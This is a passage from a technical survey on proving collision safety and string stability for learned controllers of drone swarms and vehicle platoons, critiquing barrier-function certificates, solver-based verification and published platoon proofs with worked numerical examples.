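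To resolve an unknown result, an engineer can simulate from many points in the starting set. A single collision shows that the policy is unsafe. If there is none, splitting the starting set or using a tool that computes tighter bounds may remove the overlap between the computed reachable set and the unsafe states. Bounds that widen at every step while the simulated runs stay close together suggest that the overlap comes from loose bounds rather than from the policy.

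ReBAR's one-step test is more informative when it fails. The solver returns the joint state at which it found each minimum. If that state lies outside the collision set, the vehicles are apart there but can collide one step later, so the engineer has a concrete counterexample. The test does not show whether the vehicles can reach that state from their real starting positions.

A proof of safety needs checking too. The engineer can replace the network with arbitrary commands inside the vehicle's limits and repeat the analysis. If the vehicles are still safe, as they would be over half a second with a gap of a few metres, the proof gives no evidence about the policy. The tools can also have errors. Wang and colleagues found that the sets computed by one well-known tool, CORA, did not contain the simulated runs of the 12-variable drone. The computed sets should contain every possible run, so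 plotting simulations over them is an easy check that can reveal such errors before a proof is accepted.

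## Training a safety certificate with the controller, and checking the certificate

A certificate is a function of the state. Its conditions cover only a single step, but meeting them implies safety for unlimited time, by the same kind of induction as in ReBAR's one-step test. The usual choice is a control barrier function (CBF), which engineers can write by hand for simple vehicles. For swarms, researchers often train a neural network as the CBF together with the controller, and then have to show that the trained network meets the conditions.

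### The conditions, for two robots on a rail

A CBF h gives every state x a number. For a fixed time step and a constant γ between 0 and 1, it must meet three conditions:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. h(x) < 0 at every collision state.
3. From every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed command leads to a next state x′ with h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x).

Because h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative if the controller always gives such a command, so the vehicles never reach a collision state. In continuous time, the third condition limits how fast h may fall by requiring its rate of change to be at least −α·h for some positive constant α.

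Suppose two robots face each other on a rail, can drive in both directions and must keep their centres at least 0.5 m apart. Let g be the distance between their centres and w their closing speed. Each can brake at 1 m/s², so together they can reduce w by 2 m/s every second, and they need w²/4 metres to bring it to zero.

The obvious function, h = g − 0.5, is negative exactly when the robots are too close, but it can be positive when a collision is already unavoidable. At a distance of 1 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, h is 0.5, and the robots need 1 m to stop but have only 0.5 m. The third condition must therefore fail at some point before they collide.

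Subtracting the braking distance repairs the function, giving h = g − 0.5 − w²/4 while the robots approach each other. Full braking never lowers this h, so the third condition always has a solution. At a distance of 2 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, h is 0.5. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.1, h must be at least 0.45 one step later. Coasting would lower it to 0.3, so the robots have to brake at about three quarters of their combined limit. At 10 m and the same speed, coasting lowers h from 8.5 to 8.3, well above the required 7.65, so the condition does not restrict the robots' actions.

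*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) calls a function like the first one a candidate CBF, which is valid only if a suitable command exists at every safe state. The paper adds that no general method produces valid CBFs for vehicles with limited brakes and motors, so engineers often use candidates without that guarantee.

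Condition 3 requires only that some command satisfies the inequality. A safety filter can search for such a command at run time, but a proof about a learned policy has to show that the policy's own command satisfies the inequality.

### Training a network to meet the conditions

Training turns each condition into a penalty. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) samples states from simulated runs and adds up how far h lies below 0.02 at states labelled safe, how far it lies above −0.02 at states labelled unsafe, and how far its rate of change falls short of the required value. *GCBF+* estimates the rate from the change in h between two successive time steps. This rate depends on the commands of the robot and its neighbours, so the penalty on it adjusts both the certificate and the controller. A further penalty keeps the controller's commands close to those of a central optimiser, which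 changes the commands of a simple goal-seeking controller only as much as the barrier condition requires.

The method depends heavily on how states are labelled. An earlier version, GCBFv0, labelled every collision-free state safe, which amounts to training the network to produce the faulty first function in the rail example. GCBF+ instead runs the current policy forward, for 32 steps in most experiments, and labels a state safe only if no collision follows. Collision-free states that lead to a crash are left unlabelled. In the environments with nonlinear dynamics, GCBFv0 succeeded for fewer than 10% of robots and GCBF+ for over 55%, though other changes contributed to the difference. Shortening the look-ahead to four steps lowered the safety rate. Even a 32-step look-ahead only estimates whether a state is safe, because it misses any later crash.

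Suppose training reaches zero loss, so that every sampled state meets every condition with the margin of 0.02. Without a bound on how fast the network's output can change, no finite number of samples can guarantee the conditions for the states in between. Assume the margin changes by no more than the largest change in any state variable. Then each sample guarantees the condition up to 0.02 away, and 250 evenly spaced samples cover one variable with a range of 10. Two robots in a plane have four relative variables, two for position and two for velocity, so covering them takes 250⁴ samples, or about 4 billion. Each additional neighbour multiplies the number of samples by another 4 billion.

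### One certificate for groups of any size

A CBF for a whole swarm would need every robot's state as input, so adding one robot would require a new network. In the decentralised version, which Qin and colleagues published in 2021, each robot evaluates a certificate on its own state and its neighbours' states, and all robots use the same trained weights. The group is safe if every robot's certificate value h stays non-negative.

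The number of neighbours changes during operation, but an ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, so GCBF+ uses a graph neural network. The graph's nodes are the robots and the points where their laser beams hit obstacles, and each robot is linked to every node within its sensing radius R. One small network encodes each neighbour separately, and a second assigns each neighbour a weight. The robot adds up the weighted encodings, and a final network turns the sum into h. Because a sum can have any number of terms, the same networks work however many neighbours a robot has.

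Zhang, So and colleagues prove that a function of this kind can certify a group of any size. If it meets the barrier condition for every robot in every arrangement, and every robot starts with h ≥ 0, then no robot ever collides. The theorem does not show that the trained network meets the condition, and they do not check this with a solver. Each robot's condition depends on its neighbours' motion, so it holds only if the neighbours run the policy too.

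They trained with eight robots and eight obstacles and tested with up to 1,024 robots. With 128 obstacles and either 256 or 1,024 robots, over 98% of the robots reached their goals without a collision. The area grew along with the group, so going from eight robots to 1,024 was a smaller change than it appears. The table gives the average number of other robots within sensing range, calculated from the size of the area by assuming the robots are evenly spread and ignoring the area's edges.

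| | Robots in the plane | Side length | Neighbours in range | Robots in 3D | Side length | Neighbours in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 4 | 0.3 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Test with obstacles | 1,024 | 32 | 0.8 | 1,024 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Test without obstacles | 1,024 | 8 | 13 | 1,024 | 4 | 8 |

In the tests that produced the 98% figure, a robot rarely had more than one or two others nearby. In three dimensions it had fewer neighbors than in training, and the obstacles were no denser. Local conditions determine the network's input, so these tests mostly show that many small encounters can happen side by side.

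The tests without obstacles tested the certificate much harder. In these tests, GCBF+ had the best safety rates of the methods compared at high density, but fewer robots reached their goals as density rose. Its advantage was largest for simulated cars and small quadrotors with nonlinear dynamics, where its success rate was 44 to 45 percentage points higher than that of a leading reinforcement learning method.

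These rates count individual robots. A success rate of 98% among 1,024 robots means about 20 collided or did not arrive, so every run could include a collision. The simulation also lets robots continue after a collision, which real drones can rarely do. According to Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, as of 2026 learned graph CBFs scale to more than a thousand agents, but nobody has verified the learned barriers.

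### Giving the certificate to a solver

Two papers use the solver Marabou, which takes a network and a statement about its outputs over a region of inputs, and either proves the statement or returns a counterexample, an input for which it is false. *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains drones to fly into formations. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) covers platoons and wheeled robots that must reach a goal without colliding on the way.

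| | Zhang, Li and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions checked | Sign of h | Sign of h, change of h over one step, and progress towards the goal |
| Networks involved | Simplified copy of the certificate | Certificates, controller and a learned model of the motion |
| Region | Positions classed as starting, safe or dangerous, with all observations | A bounded operating domain, without numerical limits |
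| Neighbours | As many as fit into a grid around the drone | Platoon of one leader and three followers |
| Use of counterexamples | Retrain the certificate on them with corrected values | Add 20 slightly altered copies of each, retrain certificates and controller |
| Left open by the authors | Loss of rigour from the copy; more complex dynamics | Delays, disturbances, high-dimensional systems, hardware |

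The check by Zhang, Li and colleagues covers conditions 1 and 2 but does not cover condition 3, the inductive step, and it does not include the controller. The certificate takes as input the drone's position and a grid that marks nearby cells as free or occupied, but no speeds. Two drones that hover just outside the danger distance therefore get the same h as two drones that fly fast toward each other from the same positions. The drones flying toward each other can be inside the danger distance one step later whatever they do, because in the paper's model an acceleration does not change the position until the second step. Therefore, no function with the signs that Marabou checks could satisfy condition 3 at all speeds. Crossing the danger distance is not yet a collision, because the distance includes a buffer, but the proof by induction fails there.

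Marabou also checks a different network from the one that trains the controller. The original certificate is too complex for the solver, so Zhang, Li and colleagues trained smaller networks to copy its outputs. On 100 random states, the best copy had an F1 score of 0.69. This score combines the share of the original's danger signals that the copy reproduces with the share of the copy's danger signals that match the original's. If the two shares were equal, the copy would miss about three in ten of the states that the original marks as dangerous. Larger copies were no better. A proof about the copy therefore establishes little about the original, and Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this step can weaken the guarantee.

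The counterexamples were still useful for retraining. With 32 drones, the safety rate was 0.99 on all three test maps with retraining and 0.90 or 0.91 without it. (This rate is the average share of time that drones spend outside the danger zone, so it is not comparable with the GCBF+ figures.) After five rounds of retraining, the safety rate was between 0.995 and 0.998 when the solver supplied the counterexamples and between 0.962 and 0.968 when random search did. Random search had missed violations that mattered, which supports the argument about low training loss. However, this evidence that retraining improves the policy comes from simulation, not from a proof.

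Zhou and colleagues check much more. Each vehicle has a barrier function h and a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and must shrink over time. The conditions are cooperative. The rate of change of a vehicle's h must be at least a weighted sum of its own h and its neighbours' h, where the neighbours' weights cannot be negative. If one vehicle's h reaches zero while its neighbours are still safe, the sum is at least zero, so its h cannot fall further. Similarly, one vehicle's V may rise for a while when its neighbours are far from their goals, as long as the group as a whole converges.

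Training starts from 30,000 pairs of states. Marabou then checks the vehicles one at a time, and the algorithm retrains on any counterexamples. This repeats until none remain, for at most 100 rounds. For the platoon, the resulting controller had an average time to collision of 27.9 s, compared with 27.4 s for the reinforcement learning controller it started from. The increase is small, and an average does not show the closest encounter, so the method is useful mainly for the proof it provides.

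Marabou works with discrete time steps, whereas the vehicles move continuously, and it uses learned models of the vehicles' motion. Zhou and colleagues therefore tighten each condition by an error allowance. For the barrier function it is

e = ½·T·(L_h·L_x + L_ḣ)·M + L_h·ε

where T is the time step, M is the largest possible rate of change of the state, and the L terms bound how sharply h, the vehicle's motion and the rate of change of h respond to changes in the state. The first part covers the motion between two steps and shrinks with T. The second covers the error ε of the learned motion model. Zhou and colleagues measure ε as the largest error on a grid of sample states, but the proof uses it as a bound for all states, so the old problem of gaps between samples returns in the part of the argument that was supposed to close it. A bound on how much the error can grow between grid points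 would fix this. For the platoon, the simplest remedy is to use the equations of motion directly, since they are linear and known.

The conditions also cannot hold exactly as printed. They require h to be negative on the unsafe states and at least a small positive number on all others, but h is continuous, so it cannot jump at the border. When every vehicle is at its goal, V is zero, but the error allowance requires it to decrease further, which would make it negative. A solver can verify the conditions only if the check excludes a band around the unsafe states and a small region around the goal. The paper does not give the size of either.

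### Whether a proof for a few neighbours covers a large group

Training and verification took about 37 minutes for three followers and two hours for six, and did not finish within the limits for 30. Zhou and colleagues therefore reuse the controllers and certificates for three followers in platoons of 30 and 300, with no further checking. They rely on a theorem that a new system inherits the certificates if each of its vehicles corresponds to a different vehicle of the verified system, with the same dynamics and the same neighbours. This requires the new system to have no more vehicles than the verified one, so the theorem as printed does not support the result for 30 or 300.

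A natural repair would be to let many vehicles in the long platoon correspond to one vehicle in the short one. This might work for collisions, because the rule that neighbours' weights may not be negative does not depend on the platoon's length, but it can fail for convergence. Suppose V at each vehicle falls at a rate equal to its own value but may rise at 0.6 times the value at each adjacent vehicle. These bounds guarantee that the errors shrink to zero with up to four followers, but not with five or more, because a vehicle in the middle can gain 1.2 from its neighbours and lose only 1.

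The repair would also need the local situations in small and large platoons to match. In a platoon of three followers, the vehicle behind the middle one is the last, but in a platoon of 300 it reacts to others further back, and the proof does not cover what they might make it do.

The set of neighbours also changes as the group moves. Zhou and colleagues give each controller a fixed-length list of its nearest neighbours in range and fill empty places with a constant. When a robot comes into range, its state replaces the constant, and h can jump. If h was 0.05 and the new robot lowers it by 0.1, h becomes -0.05 even though no robot broke the rule on h's rate of change. Their proof assumes that h changes smoothly, so it does not cover this jump. The same jump can occur well inside the sensing range if a closer robot displaces another from a full list.

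The definition in GCBF+ prevents such jumps when a neighbour enters or leaves range. It requires that a neighbour at the sensing radius has no effect on h, and that its effect grows smoothly from zero as it comes closer. In the trained network, the weights on neighbours approached zero near the edge of the range without any penalty to enforce it, but Zhang, So and colleagues observed this in sampled runs and did not prove it. The network computes these weights with a softmax function, whose outputs are always positive, so they can be tiny but never exactly zero. Multiplying each weight by a fixed factor that falls smoothly to zero at the radius would satisfy the requirement by construction.

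Smooth entry means that a newcomer has no influence on h at first, however fast it approaches, so the sensing range must leave enough room to react. Zhang, So and colleagues assume that it does. With a sensing range of 3 m, the two robots on the rail have 2.5 m in which to stop, which is enough for closing speeds up to about 3.2 m/s. At higher speeds, no certificate based on that sensor can be valid.

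With smooth entry, a proof for any group size becomes a finite task, at least in principle. A robot's h depends on its neighbours, and their commands depend on their own neighbours, so the solver has to consider every robot within twice the sensing radius. Only a limited number fit there without touching. In the planar GCBF+ experiments, robots have a diameter of 0.1 and sense up to a distance of 0.5, so about 90 neighbours fit within the sensing radius and about 360 robots within twice that radius. With two position and two velocity variables each, that makes more than 1,400 variables. Zhou and colleagues' complete procedure did not finish for 30 vehicles with two variables each. GCBF+ was trained with eight robots, so each had at most seven neighbours, and neither the training nor any existing check comes close to the most crowded cases. A rule that keeps robots 0.25 apart would reduce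 the maximum to 18 neighbours in range, but the certificate would also have to prove that the robots follow the rule.

A certificate can fail because of its choice of inputs, even with one vehicle and one obstacle. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) study when a barrier function that takes only relative coordinates, such as the distance and closing speed to an obstacle, carries over to new maps. The coordinates must determine their own rate of change, except for an unknown part with known limits, for which the check assumes the worst case. Their example is an aircraft that can only push upwards along its own axis. It can use its engine to slow down when approaching an obstacle from above, but from below it can only cut its thrust and let gravity slow it. A certificate that doesn't take the direction of the obstacle as an input cannot distinguish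 the two cases, and the aircraft using it flew into obstacles in their experiments.

If the coordinates pass this test, one check covers every obstacle on every map, but the guarantee holds only while the vehicle stays in the region where the check is valid. The guarantee also requires a single command to satisfy the conditions for all obstacles at once, which may not be possible in a crowd, as the earlier example of a drone between two approaching neighbours showed. Bhave and Khound check their certificate only at sampled states and boxes, and describe the result as a statistical estimate.

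### Questions for a "certified" controller

An assessor who receives a controller with a certificate could ask the following:

- Did the solver prove the condition on how h changes, using the commands of the policy itself? Correct signs alone do not keep vehicles apart.
- Are the networks in the proof the ones that will run on the vehicles, with the same weights? If a simplified copy stands in for one of them, the developer needs a proven bound on the difference.
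- What are the numerical limits of the checked region, which parts did the solver leave out, and what stops the vehicles from leaving it?
- Does h account for speed and braking limits? A quick test is to compare its value for two hovering drones with its value for two drones that approach each other at full speed from the same positions.
- How many neighbours did the proof allow, how many can physically fit within sensing range, and what could the neighbours' neighbours do?
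- By how much can h jump when a neighbour appears, disappears or loses its place in the list?
- Where do the bounds on model error, sensing error and message delay come from? A maximum over samples is a measurement and needs a margin.
- Did the last round of retraining end because the solver found no counterexample, or because it ran out of time or rounds?

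## Checking that a disturbance does not grow along a platoon

Proofs for long platoons often cover one follower at a time and assume a limit on how the vehicle ahead moves. Each follower is also the vehicle ahead of the next one, so its own motion must stay within the same limit. String stability, the property that a disturbance stays bounded however long the platoon is, helps justify this assumption.

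If every follower amplifies a disturbance by 5%, the disturbance is 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 times its original size after 10 followers and 2.65 times after 20. When the leader brakes gently at 2 m/s², the tenth follower therefore brakes at 3.3 m/s² and the twentieth at 5.3 m/s². A proof that rules out collisions by assuming the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 3 m/s² stops applying at the tenth follower, even though every vehicle runs the same controller. The braking formula in the first section avoids this problem by assuming the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as it can, but it requires longer gaps.

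### The definition

Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026), in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, use a definition that allows for disturbances at every vehicle. Let y_i be a signal of vehicle i that should stay small, such as its commanded acceleration. Let u₀ be the leader's command and ω_j the disturbance at vehicle j, for example from a slope or a wrong estimate of the vehicle's mass. A platoon that starts in perfect formation is ℓ2 disturbance string stable if every vehicle satisfies

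‖y_i‖ ≤ γ₀·‖u₀‖ + γ₁·(the largest ‖ω_j‖ in the platoon)

with constants γ₀ and γ₁ that do not depend on i. The constants may be larger than 1, but they must stay the same however many vehicles join. With 5% amplification per vehicle, no such constants exist.

The double bars stand for the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared samples. It measures the total size of a signal, so signals with the same norm can have very different peaks. A deceleration of 1 m/s² that lasts ten seconds, sampled 50 times a second, has a norm of about 22, the same as a single-sample spike of 22 m/s². The ℓ∞ version of string stability uses the largest value instead, and a platoon can have one property without the other. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) simulates five vehicles that are string stable in the ℓ2 sense but show small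 overshoots.

### String stability does not prevent collisions, or the reverse

A common hand-written cruise controller shows the difference. It commands

acceleration = k_p·(gap − standstill gap − h·v) + k_v·(v_ahead − v)

where h is the time gap, v the vehicle's own speed, and k_p and k_v are positive gains. Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, analyse it for vehicles that carry out commands at once. Speed disturbances do not grow in the ℓ2 sense exactly when h²k_p + 2hk_v ≥ 2. To guarantee collision-free driving, they require, among other conditions, h·k_v ≥ 1.

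The gains h = 1 s, k_p = 2 and k_v = 0.1 meet the first condition but not the second. If the leader brakes from 25 m/s to a stop at 6 m/s², a follower with these gains stops almost half a metre closer than its standstill gap. The follower would hit the leader only if the standstill gap were very small.

Limited brakes create a more serious problem, because a platoon that damps every disturbance its brakes can follow can still crash in an emergency. For example, h = 0.3 s, k_v = 1/h and a standstill gap of 2 m meet all the conditions in the paper, including those for collision avoidance, and give a gap of 9.5 m at 25 m/s. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower can manage only 5 m/s², their braking distances differ by 10.4 m. The follower then hits the leader at about 3 m/s, even if it brakes fully as soon as the leader does.

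The opposite case is common on the road. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) applies the same ℓ2 condition to gains calibrated on commercially available adaptive cruise control, and the gains do not meet it. A line of such cars can turn small speed changes into stop-and-go waves. These waves waste time and fuel, but they do not cause a collision if every car always keeps the gap it needs for full braking. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) therefore uses separate charts to show which gains are string stable and which are safe.

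### A learned correction with a bounded gain

Delgado and colleagues build their controller in three layers. The first is a nominal controller, a linear law with fixed gains. Its inputs are the vehicle's spacing error, its speed relative to the vehicle ahead, its acceleration and the command of the vehicle ahead. An optimiser chooses the gains so that a disturbance of size 1 causes errors of at most γ_d in one vehicle, and so that no frequency component of the command grows from one vehicle to the next. The second layer estimates the disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured acceleration, and cancels most of it.

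The third layer is a recurrent equilibrium network, which outputs a small correction to the nominal command. It is a neural network with internal memory whose weights can be constrained to bound its gain, γ_m, the largest possible ratio of output norm to input norm. Delgado and colleagues train the network offline on recorded drives, then move its weights to the nearest values that satisfy the bound. The proof uses only this bound, so it covers any network that satisfies it.

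The rest is a small-gain argument. A disturbance of size 1 causes errors of up to γ_d, and the network responds with a correction of up to γ_d·γ_m. In the worst case, this correction acts as a new disturbance and the cycle repeats. If γ_d·γ_m is less than 1, each disturbance is smaller than the one before and their sum stays finite. For example, if the product is 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

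This covers one vehicle behind an undisturbed predecessor. In a platoon, the corrections of all the vehicles ahead also reach a follower, so the condition is stricter:

γ_m·(g_ξ·γ₁ + g_ω) < 1

Here γ₁ is the constant from the definition, calculated for the nominal platoon. The two g terms bound how strongly the predecessor's command and the disturbances affect a vehicle's errors.

Delgado and colleagues do not report the gain of their trained network, but they publish enough numbers to work out what the two conditions require. A constant disturbance is enough to show that γ_d is at least 1.9, so the condition for one vehicle limits γ_m to about 0.5. For the platoon, their formula gives a γ₁ of at least 45,000, which limits γ_m to roughly 0.00001. A correction that weak would have no measurable effect on the vehicles, but the network in their experiments did have a measurable effect, so it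 almost certainly did not meet the condition for string stability. The large γ₁ comes from adding up worst cases in the proof and does not mean that the real platoon amplifies anything 45,000 times. Delgado and colleagues leave less restrictive gain conditions to future work, and the string-stability guarantee for these parameters depends on finding them.

The experiments used three model cars, one leader and two followers, with a time gap of 1 s. Adding the network reduced the typical (root-mean-square) spacing error from 21.7 to 12.8 cm for the first follower and from 13.6 to 11.9 cm for the second. Speed errors fell by about 30% for both. The second follower's spacing error was 63% of the first's without the network and 93% with it, so the network made the errors smaller, but they hardly shrank from one car to the next. Two followers are too few to test string stability, and this result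 suggests that a test with more cars is needed.

The theorems also assume that the vehicle applies every commanded force exactly. Delgado and colleagues state that they neglect actuator limits and that the guarantee holds only for a system without them. The guarantee therefore does not cover the hardest braking, when the brakes reach their limit. It also does not set a minimum gap for gentler driving.

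### A learned controller verified for three vehicles

Shaham and Padir, in *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon*, give the network full control. Each follower measures its distance and speed relative to the car ahead, uses no radio, and tries to hold a constant distance. As the first section described, a solver checks that the output of a second network, which measures the platoon's deviation from formation, falls at every step.

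The solver confirmed this for up to three vehicles. For larger platoons, the procedure ran for 1,000 rounds, about 18 hours, without success, even when it allowed only very small deviations. The cars in the experiment ran a different network, which Shaham and Padir trained for a platoon of five but did not verify.

| Condition | Platoons of two or three | Network on the real cars | Network for 100 simulated vehicles |
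|---|---|---|---|
| Return to formation | Proved within a bounded region | Trained for | Trained for |
| Minimum distance | Trained for | Penalty below 0.25 m | Penalty below 2 m |
| No growth along the platoon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The abstract of the first version mentions "stability and safety certificates", but the conclusion of the later version claims only a stability certificate for small platoons and leaves safety certificates to future work. The printed formula for the stability check also has a wrong sign, so it allows the measure of deviation to grow slightly at each step, whereas the theory requires it to shrink. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who reuses the method should check the code.

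The test platoon had four F1Tenth cars, small racing models, on an oval track of about 4 by 8 m. The leader ran a conventional controller, drove at 1.5 to 4 m/s for 30 seconds and then stopped suddenly. The three followers aimed for a distance of 0.75 m. In ten runs, the learned controller caused no collisions, while cars with a linear controller sometimes hit one another at the final stop.

In the simulation with 100 vehicles spaced 5 m apart, the leader accelerated from 20 to 25 m/s and then slowed down. Again there were no collisions in ten runs, although the errors spread down the platoon. The leader never made an emergency stop, so these runs don't show whether 5 m would be enough to prevent a collision if it did.

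### A certificate for string stability itself

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, check string stability directly on the trained networks. As in the method by Zhou, Wu and Yang in the previous section, each vehicle has a Lyapunov function V_i, which measures how far it is from equilibrium. At every step, a solver must show that

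next V_i ≤ (weighted sum of the vehicle's own V and its neighbours' V) + ψ·(size of the disturbance)

where ψ is a constant and the weights for each vehicle add up to less than 1. Suppose they add up to 0.9. The largest V in the platoon then falls by at least 10% per step, apart from what the disturbance adds, so it cannot settle above 10ψ times the size of the disturbance. The number of vehicles does not appear in this bound.

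The solver checks each vehicle together with its immediate neighbours. Like the method in the previous section, it uses a learned model of the vehicles' motion, but also bounds how much the model's error can grow between the sampled states. The bound requires a known limit on how sharply the real vehicle's motion changes with its state.

This approach works with nonlinear models, so the model could include braking limits. But the condition has to hold at every state in the checked region, and a vehicle already braking fully may be unable to meet it. Zhou and colleagues tested the method in simulation on platoons that mix automated and human-driven cars, on drone formations and on small power grids.

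### What hand-designed controllers guarantee under input limits

As of 2026, the strongest guarantees covering both collision avoidance and disturbance growth are for controllers without a neural network. Theodosis and colleagues modify the cruise controller above so that its reaction to spacing errors fades near zero speed and near the speed limit. They prove that any number of vehicles stay apart and within the speed limit, and that speed disturbances do not grow in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ sense.

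The proof assumes no limit on how hard the vehicles can brake. However, if a platoon starts at its desired gaps and a steady speed, each follower's deceleration is a running average of the deceleration ahead, so it never exceeds the hardest braking ahead. The guarantee then also holds for real brakes, provided they respond at once and no follower's brakes are weaker than those of a vehicle ahead. The crash in the earlier example happened because the follower's brakes were weaker.

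*Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026) includes unequal limits on braking and propulsion in its proof. Each follower measures only its own speed and the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. Its required gap includes the difference in braking distance, calculated for the weakest brakes in the platoon under the worst slope and disturbance. The paper proves that, for any number of vehicles, none collide and no command exceeds its limit.

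The guarantee requires a very long gap between vehicles. In the first simulated case, with speeds below 10 m/s, the theorem requires a time gap of about 4.6 s, and the simulation used 5 s. The second case mixes vehicles of 400 and 2,600 kg at speeds of up to 26 m/s. For this case the theorem requires more than 385 s, which is about 10 km at top speed. The simulation used 1.1 s, which the guarantee does not cover, and the smallest gap was 30 cm.

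Their version of string stability is also weaker than the usual one. It keeps each follower's speed within the range of speeds the vehicle ahead has driven so far, plus a fixed offset, and these offsets can add up along the platoon. In the first case, their formula gives an offset of about 1.4 m/s per vehicle, so after seven followers the bound is no tighter than the speed limit. In simulations, however, the largest deviation from the leader's speed was about 7.2 m/s with five followers and did not increase with up to 100 followers.

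Trakas and colleagues also capped the commands of an earlier hand-designed controller, whose proof assumed unlimited brakes, and let the leader brake at up to 9 m/s². After 0.13 s, with the vehicles still more than 20 m apart, the first follower left the range in which the controller's equations are defined, so the proof no longer applied. The learned controller of Delgado and colleagues could lose its guarantee in the same way, because its proof also assumes unlimited brakes.

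### What simulated speed profiles miss

Platoon controllers trained by reinforcement learning rarely come with such proof. Zhou and colleagues report that string stability usually enters training only as a term in the reward or loss. Researchers usually assess it by simulating a leader that follows a given speed profile and measuring how the disturbance changes from vehicle to vehicle. For example, the learned six-vehicle platoon in the first section followed recorded highway trajectories.

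Engineers test hand-designed controllers in the same way. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports simulations with US06, a standard speed profile for aggressive driving. The measured amplification increased along the platoon with a time gap of 0.2 s, but not with gaps above 0.4 s. The result for the larger gaps supports string stability for US06 and closely similar profiles, but results can differ for other profiles.

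With h = 1 s, k_p = 0.2 and k_v = 0.4, for example, the cruise controller from earlier reduces speed changes that repeat every 5 seconds to about a third of their size at each vehicle, so it would look excellent in a test with short, brisk braking. But it amplifies changes that repeat every 21 seconds by 11% per vehicle, which makes them 2.7 times as large after ten followers. For a linear controller, an engineer can calculate the gain at every frequency and find the worst one. A neural network's response can also depend on the current speed and the size of the disturbance, so a test has to vary these as well. Approximating the network by a linear controller makes the calculation possible again, but Zhou and colleagues consider the approximation error too large for a rigorous check.

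Slow growth is easy to miss in a short platoon. A disturbance that grows by 5% per vehicle is only 28% larger after five followers, a difference that noise and variation between runs can obscure.

Message delay can make a controller amplify disturbances that it would otherwise not amplify. Suppose a follower uses h = 0.5 s, k_p = 0.2 and k_v = 0.7, and adds the acceleration that the vehicle ahead reports by radio. If messages arrive and commands take effect instantly, the follower does not amplify any frequency. With a message delay of 0.1 s, it amplifies some frequencies by about 6%. A platoon that sends messages every 100 milliseconds can have a delay this long even if no messages are lost. Delays in the engine and brakes have a similar effect. In *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons*, the controller becomes strongly oscillatory and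 string unstable as these delays increase, unless it compensates for them.

Researchers have derived string-stability conditions that account for radio delay, but for hand-designed controllers. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) assumes a constant delay and approximates it in a simple way that is accurate only for slow changes. Real delays vary at random. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) notes that designing for the longest possible delay is overly conservative, so its conditions use the delay's probability distribution. These conditions concern expected behaviour, so a platoon that satisfies them can still amplify a disturbance while several consecutive messages arrive late. A proof that vehicles will not collide needs a separate bound for that case if it relies on string stability.

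## Proving safety on a simpler model and carrying the result over to the network

An engineer can also start from a set of rules instead of the trained network. The engineer first proves, without reference to the network, that every controller obeying the rules keeps the vehicles apart. To connect this proof to the trained policy, either a solver proves that the network obeys the rules in every relevant state, or a monitor checks each command while the vehicles run. Proofs about rules can cover unlimited time and any number of vehicles, but for learned policies, the connection to the network has been the weaker part.

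### Proofs for hand-written platoons

The rules come from earlier work on hand-written controllers. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, modelled a follower f and a leader l on a straight lane. The leader may accelerate at up to A and brake at up to B whenever it likes. The follower can count on a braking rate of at least b, which may be lower than B, and it gets new data at least every ε seconds. The follower is safely behind the leader if

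x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

where x is position and v is speed. Like the braking formula in the first section, this compares the points where the two cars would stop, but it allows for unequal speeds. If the follower has room to accelerate fully for ε seconds and still stop in time, it may choose any command. Otherwise it must brake, or stand still if it has already stopped. With the theorem prover KeYmaera, Loos and colleagues proved that the two cars never collide, however long they drive.

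The relation is also transitive, so if car 1 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 3, then car 1 is safely behind car 3. Loos and colleagues used this to extend the proof to any number of cars in a lane, then to cars that merge in and out, and then to any number of lanes. Only the two-car part contains the equations of motion, so an engineer can substitute a different controller after proving it safe for two cars. The proof does not need string stability because every follower allows for the car ahead braking as hard as possible. However, in the model, sensor data are exact and accelerations take effect immediately.

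Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, divided the problem differently. They checked each vehicle's decision-making program with a model checker, which explores all the states of a model, and checked the timing separately with timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, treated space as a third part because checking the whole system at once is often infeasible. The theorems of Rashid and colleagues, written in higher-order logic for identical vehicles, require the spacing error to shrink from each vehicle to the next at every frequency. This requirement is a form of string stability, so the theorems do not rule out collisions.

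### Rules for a neural highway car

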